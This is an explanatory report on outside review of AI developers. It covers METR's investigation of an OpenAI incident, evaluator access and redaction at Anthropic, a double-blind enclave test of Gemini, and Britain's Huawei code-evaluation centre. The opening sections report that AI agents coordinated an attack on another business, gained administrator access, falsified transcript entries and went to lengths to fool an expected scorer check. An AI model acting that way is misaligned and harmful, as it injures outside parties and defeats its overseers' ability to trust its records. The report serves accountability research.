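OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its internal investigation or what it planned to fix.

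METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of AI models, worth roughly $400,000. METR couldn't pay salaries with model credits, so they gave it less reason to please OpenAI than a fee would have. A fee can bias an auditor, as it did with pollution auditors in India. But the investigators still depended on OpenAI for the models they used to read its data.

The investigators did not need a description of any model's architecture for this. One of the models was unreleased, and Wijk and colleagues refer to it only by OpenAI's term, "highly-persistent internal model". But they did need to know something about the system around the agents. The agents went to great lengths because they expected the scorer to check how each of them had obtained its answer. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never built that check, and answers the agents already had would have passed. Someone who had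 only the transcripts could easily have assumed the check existed.

### What two days would have missed

The investigators repeatedly saw the word PHASEONE in the agents' messages and reasoning, and at first they thought it was a phase of a joint project. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. A report written after the two days OpenAI first offered might have described the projects fairly well but missed the agent that coordinated them.

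This investigation is good evidence for Charnock and colleagues' argument that time matters as much as access. The investigators had access to raw reasoning and willing staff from the first visit but still misread a central fact for more than two weeks.

Some gaps remained after the third visit. The agents had used other, smaller message boards, and the data missed a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues write that they don't know why.

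The three investigators also had far more text than they could read. If all three had done nothing but read for six eight-hour days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript, and the transcripts were extremely long. They therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the credits, so OpenAI models were presumably helping to judge the behaviour of other OpenAI models.

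This weakened some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board is close to a simple count, but the estimate that about 60% of the messages and files related to the attack is less certain, because a person or program had to decide what each one was about. The program that sorted messages by purpose was so poor at separating two kinds of cheating that the investigators merged them in one of their charts. They also reconstructed many of the times in their charts. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale.

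Outsiders can't check how often the AI readers went wrong. The team published an appendix on its methods but not its code or the prompts it gave the AI, as Cotra (2026) acknowledges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay giving her personal views. An outsider would also need the transcripts, which OpenAI did not release.

### How the redaction right worked

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, which included nearly everything the investigators had seen. When it wanted something removed, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would give readers a rough idea of what was missing.

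The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of them, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They put paraphrases in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of. OpenAI also removed part of the coordinating agent's name and some quantities, including details about transcript length.

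A paraphrase is a poor substitute for an agent's own words when the question is why the agent did something. In one paraphrased passage, an agent notices traces of other users and remarks that this is important. Readers cannot tell whether the agent used a word as strong as "important" or the investigators chose it. Companies have reason to keep raw reasoning private, because a rival can train a model to imitate it, but it is hard to see what a rival could do with 100 short passages that it could not do with 30. If particular passages revealed something about OpenAI's training methods, OpenAI could have removed those passages without limiting the total number.

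At the top of the report, the investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This means that the investigators describe the gap wherever OpenAI removed something important, not that OpenAI removed nothing important. The statement is useful because without it readers would have to guess whether important information was missing, and a company could make a large cut and hope that nobody noticed. METR had used the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report*, so OpenAI knew what to expect.

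The statement covers only missing information. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and they write in a footnote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stand by their substantive claims.

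Few reviewers admit this, and it limits the report more seriously than the free credits do. METR can do this work without a fee but not without an invitation, and the next invitation depends partly on how the last report went. Readers don't know which judgement calls were affected, but they can reasonably assume that the pressure was towards gentler wording and read the report's praise of OpenAI with that in mind.

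### Narrow scope and deep access

Three weeks later, the blogger SE Gyges made the case against relying on METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The piece is about Anthropic, but the argument applies to OpenAI too. Gyges contends that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that the company can take away. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

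Social ties do not show that anyone wrote anything untrue. The point about authority is harder to answer. The investigators got fuller data because OpenAI chose to invite them back. If it had refused, they could only have reported that the data were incomplete.

The dates in scope also limited what the investigation could cover. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents gained administrator access to the internal software system towards the end of that period. The compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure came afterwards, so the outside account stops just as OpenAI's own systems were becoming the target. The investigators had some data from after 13 July, but they ended their charts at that date because later activity was out of scope. People who wanted to know whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner, or whether its repairs were adequate, had to rely on OpenAI. The company's own report drew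 on the investigators' work, but they did not see it before publication or check its claims.

The investigators defend the exercise by saying that OpenAI gave them unusually deep access unusually early, while it was still working out what had happened. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them run AI models at very high speed to analyse the material, and had its staff answer questions and collect data during a busy period. They call the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigation of such incidents. Cotra adds that anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can. That seems overstated, since she had read passages that OpenAI did not let her quote, but the report contains enough detail for a reader to disagree with it.

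OpenAI's conduct supports part of this defence. A company that wanted only a reassuring document could have stopped after the first visit, and would not have let outsiders publish a detailed account of its agents attacking another business. On balance, the report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but almost no evidence of how well OpenAI prevented, noticed or responded to their actions.

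### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators working inside the company. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others.

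Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that the comparison fails because Anthropic can send its evaluators away. Gyges is right about the difference in access, since a bank supervisor's access comes from the law, while METR's comes from the company it is examining. But an embedded team could still learn much that a visiting team would miss, because it can watch how a company makes decisions over several months and doesn't have to request every document by name.

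How useful this is to anyone else depends on what the team may publish. Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, several weeks after their public statements. By 8 October, according to one of the two people, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed.

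Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its work with reviewers. It said that reviewers it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. A new firm may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic doesn't need the power to withhold approval, because it could send corrections or publish a reply instead.

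The description of Anthropic's established reviewers also seems to match how Anthropic behaved better than it matches its contracts. A week after the Reuters story, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text, but did neither. The reviewers had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced new terms for its evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

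OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and reviewers can say when it has made large cuts. Wijk and colleagues had worked under a similar arrangement in August. Neither company's explanation contradicts the claim that it had asked for more during the negotiations, though anonymous sources close to a negotiation may have their own reasons for talking to the press.

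### The fear of leaks

Both companies were worried that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the parties were discussing two precautions: having company employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Outside reviewers attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near-misses and increased its security spending.

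Neither precaution would have stopped these attackers, who came in over the internet. Both would also make the evaluators' work harder. An employee with doubts about a safety test is likely to say less while a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies at once would burden an organisation with few qualified staff and complicate comparisons between companies, like METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. The ban does at least address the danger the companies named, a person who moves between rivals with the secrets of both.

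Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If so, security alone cannot solve the problem, because evaluators who keep the information secret may still be unable to explain to the public how they reached their conclusion.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

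Anthropic announced its new terms two days after the Reuters story. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Evaluators would see nonpublic safety information, including details of computing power and training, and would share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

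The announcement also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, had been Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays the firm and, according to Stan, Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way.

Press reports emphasized different parts of METR's terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the six METR employees could publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions were accurate, and METR's first results under the new terms show how wide the range is between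 a veto and full freedom to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work from 12 August, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. This amounts to nearly 140 working days, compared with at most 18 on site at OpenAI. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It again took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

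METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

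| Work published in 2026 | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues on OpenAI, August | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Capped raw quotations at 30; removed part of a name and some quantities |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | Veto publication; redact any part | Redacted nothing |
| METR on Anthropic's research, November | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

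Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it. That review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it contained few secrets worth removing. The November team had seen far more, and far more was removed from its report. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that deeper access will tend to produce longer redactions. They also suggest that a company can keep a promise to let evaluators publish their "key findings" while removing most of the reasons for them.

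Anthropic did let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

The missing evidence matters because the remaining evidence is ambiguous. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on a combined index of benchmark scores, which gives 1.9. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR also guesses that AI accounts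 for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. An outside economist or statistician can challenge the benchmark figures but has much less evidence for assessing the 80% figure.

Cotra had argued against this kind of result in September. She wrote that the science of these risks is so young that outsiders most need evidence from evaluators, published in enough detail for other scientists to draw their own conclusions and to tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Companies could also learn from it what their competitors were doing about safety. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Other scientists have not seen this material, which is where they could have helped most.

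## A test of Gemini in which neither side saw the other's secrets

At Anthropic, METR's evaluators learned a great deal that the company then kept out of their report. A reviewer who never learns a company's secrets can't leak them, so the company has one less reason to cut the report. On 27 August 2026, Google announced a pilot in which outside organisations had tested one of its Gemini models without seeing its weights and without showing Google their questions.

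### Two sets of secrets

Most reviewers test a private model by sending it questions through the developer's API. The developer's servers have to read a question to answer it, so the developer ends up with a copy of the test. If those questions later end up in training data, deliberately or by accident, the next model may score well without being any safer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. A developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the reviewer cannot check.

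A reviewer who had the model's weights could run the test on its own computers without showing the developer the questions. Developers almost never agree to this, because anyone with the weights has a copy of the product. Trask and colleagues, who describe the pilot in a technical report, know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret. They call the problem the dual confidentiality dilemma, since one side has to give the other something valuable and trust that it won't be misused.

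### The participants and their questions

Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and its cloud business supplied the machine. The non-profit OpenMined wrote PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose director, Miles Brundage, also led the work on AI Assurance Levels. AVERI used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry non-profit MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

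Google was not risking its most valuable secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes that Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and that it had been generally available since July 2025.

### From launch to shutdown

The test ran in a secure enclave. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party pays for the machine and starts the enclave, and each side then requests a signed report of the software running inside. This is remote attestation, as in Google's Private AI Compute, but here two parties who distrust each other both check the same machine. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys when it starts and includes the public key in the signed report. Each side therefore knows that anything it encrypts with that key will go to the software it has checked.

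Either side can first upload a mock version of its model or test, in the right format but with invented contents, so that the other can write code that works with it. The two sides then send the real weights and questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. Each side reviews the code the other wants to run, and nothing runs until both approve.

In AVERI's test, Gemini answered the questions inside the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the questions nor the responses. The last step is to shut the enclave down, which destroys the key to everything in its memory.

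The whole model fitted on a single NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI. Trask and colleagues say the encryption reduces computing speed by less than 5%, though this is NVIDIA's figure from 2023 and not a measurement from the pilot. They found that the main demand was on people's time, mostly for legal agreements and reading code.

### Hidden code that cannot send data out

Approving code normally means reading it, and both sides had code they did not want to show. The program that runs Gemini reveals much about the model's architecture, and an evaluator's program may reveal what the evaluator counts as a failure. But if AVERI approved code it had not read, that code might copy the questions and send them to Google.

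The proposed solution relies on secret programs being built from ordinary parts. A language model mostly adds and multiplies large tables of numbers, and public libraries such as PyTorch contain functions for this. The developer's secret is which functions it uses, in what order and on tables of what size. Each side may therefore redact passages of its code if they call only functions on an agreed list. No function on the list can send data over a network or save it where another program could send it. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden passages, and the enclave attests to the result. AVERI would then know that a hidden passage does arithmetic, but not which arithmetic.

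If none of the permitted functions can send data out, no combination of them can either. However, the test results have to leave the enclave and go to the evaluator, who could in principle disguise pieces of the weights as results. Trask and colleagues therefore want the evaluator's list to also exclude functions that could reveal the developer's secrets.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini uses some of Google's own functions that are not in any public library, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues admit that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", and say that AVERI knew this and accepted it. The secrecy of AVERI's questions therefore rested partly on Google's word about code AVERI could not check. The announcement by Isaac and colleagues does not mention this exception and states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

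### How Gemini did

Nobody outside the pilot knows how Gemini did. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report, containing comments and some small-scale figures, and that the partners published no safety score. Since the partners presented the pilot as a trial of the method, the lack of a published score is not evidence that Gemini did badly. But a score would have revealed nothing about the weights, so protecting trade secrets does not explain why they didn't publish one. An enclave controls who can read the data during a test but doesn't affect whether anyone publishes the result.

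AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is a think tank that runs pilots and does not aim to become a regular auditor. Fifteen of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who is also at OpenMined. Most of the others work for organisations that took part. The report openly describes the pilot's weaknesses, but no outsider has yet examined the pilot.

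### Google as owner, host and checker

Trask and colleagues argue that the host of an enclave cannot read the enclave's contents without the chip manufacturer's help. They write that the host's only special power is to switch the machine off.

In the pilot, Google was both the host and the company from which AVERI was hiding its questions, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they cannot rebuild a particular version and get the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys. Google could have had a smaller role, because another company can run the service that verifies such a report.

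The machine stood in Google's data centre, a problem that a different verifier would not have solved. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections cheaply and without the manufacturer's help. They also report that Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, so users have to trust their cloud company.

Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the questions, and doing so would have risked a scandal over a few test prompts for a cheap, year-old model. A company would have a stronger incentive to read a government's secret test of hacking ability, which is the kind of use Isaac and colleagues think matters most.

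A neutral host would help the evaluator. OpenMined had used one in a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified it. But neither side had a real secret to protect, because the model was GPT-2, which is public, and the test was five rows from a public set of biology questions. If Google had put Gemini on Microsoft's machines, it would have had to trust a competitor with the weights.

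The 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture. This was harmless because GPT-2 is public, but in 2026 Trask and colleagues still listed software that masks a model's architecture as future work.

### Whether customers get the tested model

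AVERI's grades apply to the weights that Google loaded into the enclave. The pilot does not show whether Google uses the same weights to serve its customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the ways a provider might, deliberately or by mistake, serve something other than the model it names: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a model from another family, or one with further training.

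Customers have trouble detecting this from the answers. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only text output from the service, but the auditor also needs the genuine model's weights to run it for comparison. Honest providers also choose their own system prompts and settings, usually without documenting them, and an auditor can mistake the effects of these choices for a different model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) finds that many existing checks assume access that commercial services don't give.

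*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing this gap with a public log. An enclave runs the auditor's code and questions on a model, signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and adds the statement to the log. The company later offers the model to the public from another enclave, which looks up the statement and does not start if the hash of the model it receives is different. With each reply, the user also receives a signed record linking the prompt, the reply, the audit result and the model's hash. Someone harmed by a reply could use this record to show a court or regulator which model produced it and how that model had scored.

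The Cambridge team built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small public model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The enclaves could not use AI chips, so the prototype produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the same model on an ordinary AI chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of this difference should disappear on chips like the one in the Gemini pilot.

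A harder problem is that the enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version. Their scheme lets a company sell the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. The enclave can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full one 58.9%, a gap due partly to the compression. Their rates of toxic replies were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but a regulator would have to decide how large a difference to allow.

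The scheme also requires trusting the hardware's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on machines from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. Using several machines makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, because a thief needs to break into only one of them.

A matching hash for the weights doesn't show what instructions a company gives the model. Larkfield could rewrite its system prompt every day without changing the hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. If Larkfield's assistant ran on such a service, people could see whether its instructions had changed since the last review.

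### Looking inside the model without taking it away

An enclave can also give reviewers white-box access. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used enclaves to record and alter the activations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the encryption slowed this work by about 33%, compared with about 7% when the model was only answering questions. (They work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclaves that Pour Demain used.)

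The delay comes from the instructions that the main processor sends to the AI chip. It has to send hundreds to produce each token, and in an enclave everything that passes between the two is encrypted. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command, but the tool for reading activations cannot work during a replay, so the processor has to send every instruction separately. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that better software could avoid part of the delay, and even a third more computing time is worthwhile for examining a model that its developer would otherwise not open at all.

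Reviewers could use this method for the white-box tests that Casper and colleagues want, but the developer would have to agree to each program before it ran. A reviewer who noticed something odd and wanted to try another approach would need approval again. That would be a handicap in an investigation like the one at OpenAI, where important discoveries came from following up surprises.

### Questions an enclave cannot answer

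The enclave guarantees that AVERI put its questions to the model Google loaded, but not that the questions were good. MLCommons itself warns that doing well on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, so the prompts are unlike much of what real users type. The results also vary considerably with the choice of prompts. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the working group behind the benchmark includes AI developers such as Amazon and Anthropic, as well as AVERI. The public cannot judge the reserve questions because they are secret. Schnabl and colleagues propose that a regulator agree to the auditor's code and questions beforehand, which seems the best available solution.

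The method suits a reviewer who already knows what to measure. It could show how often a model helps with requests for a weapon, whether a new version does so less often, or whether the rate stays under a legal limit. The developer could not have prepared for the exact questions. The method could also let a reviewer search private training data. But in Anthropic's auditing game, the teams had to notice a strange habit before they knew what to search for.

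Documents help reviewers most in choosing what to measure. A reviewer who had seen neither Larkfield's test records nor its design would probably put the wrong questions into the enclave, and the answers would be secure but of little use. The reviewer would still have to read the code to learn how Larkfield enforces its refund limit.

An enclave does not help reviewers find out what people at a company knew and did. For example, no test of Opus 4.6 would have revealed how Anthropic handled its staff survey.

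## Huawei's source code and the British evaluation centre

The Gemini pilot let outsiders test a model while showing them as little of it as possible. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, by contrast, paid a team of security specialists in Britain from 2010 to study its source code and equipment, and gave them access to its engineers. By 2018 the officials who supervised the work had become less confident in Huawei's products.

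### A laboratory inside Huawei

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. It later sold equipment to Vodafone, EE, O2 and others, and the government wanted assurance that using this equipment did not endanger national security. In 2010 Huawei and the government agreed that the company would open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for weaknesses in the products it sold to British operators.

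*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) reports that Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the staff's security vetting, which was as strict as that for intelligence officers. The managing director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Huawei drafted the job description for his successor, GCHQ agreed to it, and a GCHQ official chaired the interviews.

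In 2013 a parliamentary committee called for closer supervision of the centre. The National Security Adviser then reviewed it and judged it the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers, but recommended an Oversight Board. The Board first met in 2014. GCHQ chaired it, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. If members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say.

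The Board reported every year on the centre's work. The government also paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with it. The first audit found that Huawei's British managers had been setting bonuses for the centre's staff without consulting its management. The 2019 audit found that three reports on minor faults had reached Huawei before they reached officials and operators. The auditors had no major concerns in either year, but they did not assess the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC did itself.

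Huawei paid its reviewers' salaries, while METR takes no fee from the AI companies it reviews. But Huawei had less control over the results than those companies do. The NCSC approved the list of products to be examined, and from 2012 the centre sent its findings to officials, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. Huawei's executives on the Board also agreed to every annual report discussed here, including the most damning one.

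### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

In 2014 the centre had 25 staff and completed five product evaluations, which examine one product in isolation, and four solution evaluations, which examine products as part of an operator's network. The Board's *Annual Report 2016* lists 30 staff and ten product evaluations for 2015. Recruitment was slow because staff needed rare skills and strict vetting. Between April and December 2015, 359 applications led to nine accepted offers, and one of those nine recruits withdrew before starting.

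In each of its first three reports, including the *Annual Report 2017*, the Board described the risks to national security as "sufficiently mitigated". In the *Annual Report 2018* it said it could give "only limited assurance" that they were. The table shows what the Board reported from 2018 to 2021.

| Year of the work | Product evaluations | Vulnerabilities | Builds matched to source code | The Board's conclusion |
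|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | A "significant number" | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Several hundred vulnerabilities and issues | 1 | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Significantly more than in 2018 | 8 | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | No total given; Huawei fixed all those reported | 8 | Progress on specific faults; no overall improvement in quality |

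The centre examined more products in 2018 than in 2017, and the NCSC attributed the rise in vulnerabilities in 2019 to better detection and a few badly written components. The increases therefore do not show that the products were getting worse. The faults were often basic, such as default passwords and programs that a malformed message could crash.

Huawei's engineering had not suddenly deteriorated before the Board changed its conclusion. In 2011, reviewers first tried to match the source code to the finished products. They failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016 and supplied it during 2017, and each new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

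For about six years, reviewers who supposedly had complete access were working from incomplete code, so the Board's favourable conclusions in 2015 and 2016 deserve less weight. In 2017 the Board disclosed the problem but still called the risks sufficiently mitigated, which is hard to reconcile with its decision a year later.

The Board explained in 2020 that "limited assurance" meant Huawei's way of developing and supporting its products made the long-term risks hard to manage, and that the term was not a comment on how secure British networks were at the time.

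### Matching the code to the equipment

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file the equipment runs. The centre tried to establish build equivalence by compiling Huawei's code itself and comparing the result with the binary Huawei had released. The two could differ, as long as the reviewers could explain any differences.

Huawei's methods made this very difficult. Some of its compilers could produce different binaries from the same code. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre could not easily recreate many of these conditions in Banbury.

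Huawei and the centre chose four products for a trial. By the 2018 report they had succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. The NCSC and the centre concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch.

The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019. Huawei promised equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020, but Huawei was still achieving this through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. In 2019 the four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, which added to the centre's work because it had to analyse each one.

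Remote attestation, which Google uses in Private AI Compute, can show which binary a machine is running, but it would not have shown which source code the binary was built from. The Board noted in 2019 that even a perfect match between source and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

### Seventy copies of the same library

In June 2018 the Board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai. Huawei described how it kept track of the components in its products and offered evidence that its staff followed this procedure. The NCSC then picked a component itself, OpenSSL, a widely used library that encrypts network connections. Searches of Huawei's live development database showed that its products were allowed to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known vulnerabilities.

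The centre next compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL and 304 partial ones. Huawei had cut these to six complete copies and 17 partial ones in the newer version, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

The reviewers also checked whether programmers had followed Huawei's own rules for handling memory. Unsafe copying functions, unlike safe ones, don't check that the destination has enough room for the data, so an attacker who sends too much may be able to overwrite other parts of memory and take control. On a circuit board that handles traffic from untrusted sources, unsafe versions made up about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions and 22% of those to a family that copies text.

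Some of the code was also misleading. In a few places, programmers had defined a function with "safe" in its name that just called the unsafe one. Elsewhere they called a safe function but gave it the size of the data where it needed the size of the destination, so the check always passed. The equivalent at Larkfield would be a refund tool that compares each refund with itself instead of with £300. The Board wrote that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

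Reviewers can report a fault like this, but the company has to find every other place where it occurs. A single copy of a library needs only one repair, but a company with hundreds of full and partial copies, some of them modified, may repair the one in the report and miss the rest. Some serious vulnerabilities that the centre had reported were still present in newer versions. The NCSC concluded that Huawei had limited ability to know what was in any given build or to trace a fault to its cause. More reviewers would have found more faults, but they would not have improved Huawei's ability to do either.

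### What Huawei repaired

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years improving it. The Board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". The Board had already asked for a plan to repair one product, the 4G base station, but most of the document Huawei submitted in October 2018 was a general security analysis, and four weeks later the company had made no substantive progress. The centre had described many of the underlying problems in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

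Huawei did better when officials gave it a specific fault to fix, such as its use of an old operating system that the supplier would stop fully supporting in 2020. A vulnerability in one program running on that system could expose all the others. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards in Britain. They dealt with another 35% during 2020, despite the pandemic, and a further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% still to be dealt with.

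In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks, and operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to reduce the risk. Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities on time but added a command that could switch off other layers of protection. The NCSC had also told Huawei to rewrite the faulty code completely. By the end of 2020 all the original vulnerabilities were gone, but Huawei had rewritten only some of the code.

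The Board's 2021 report records both this progress and "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering. Both can be true because a company can fix every problem on a list without changing its engineering practices.

### Why Britain removed Huawei's equipment

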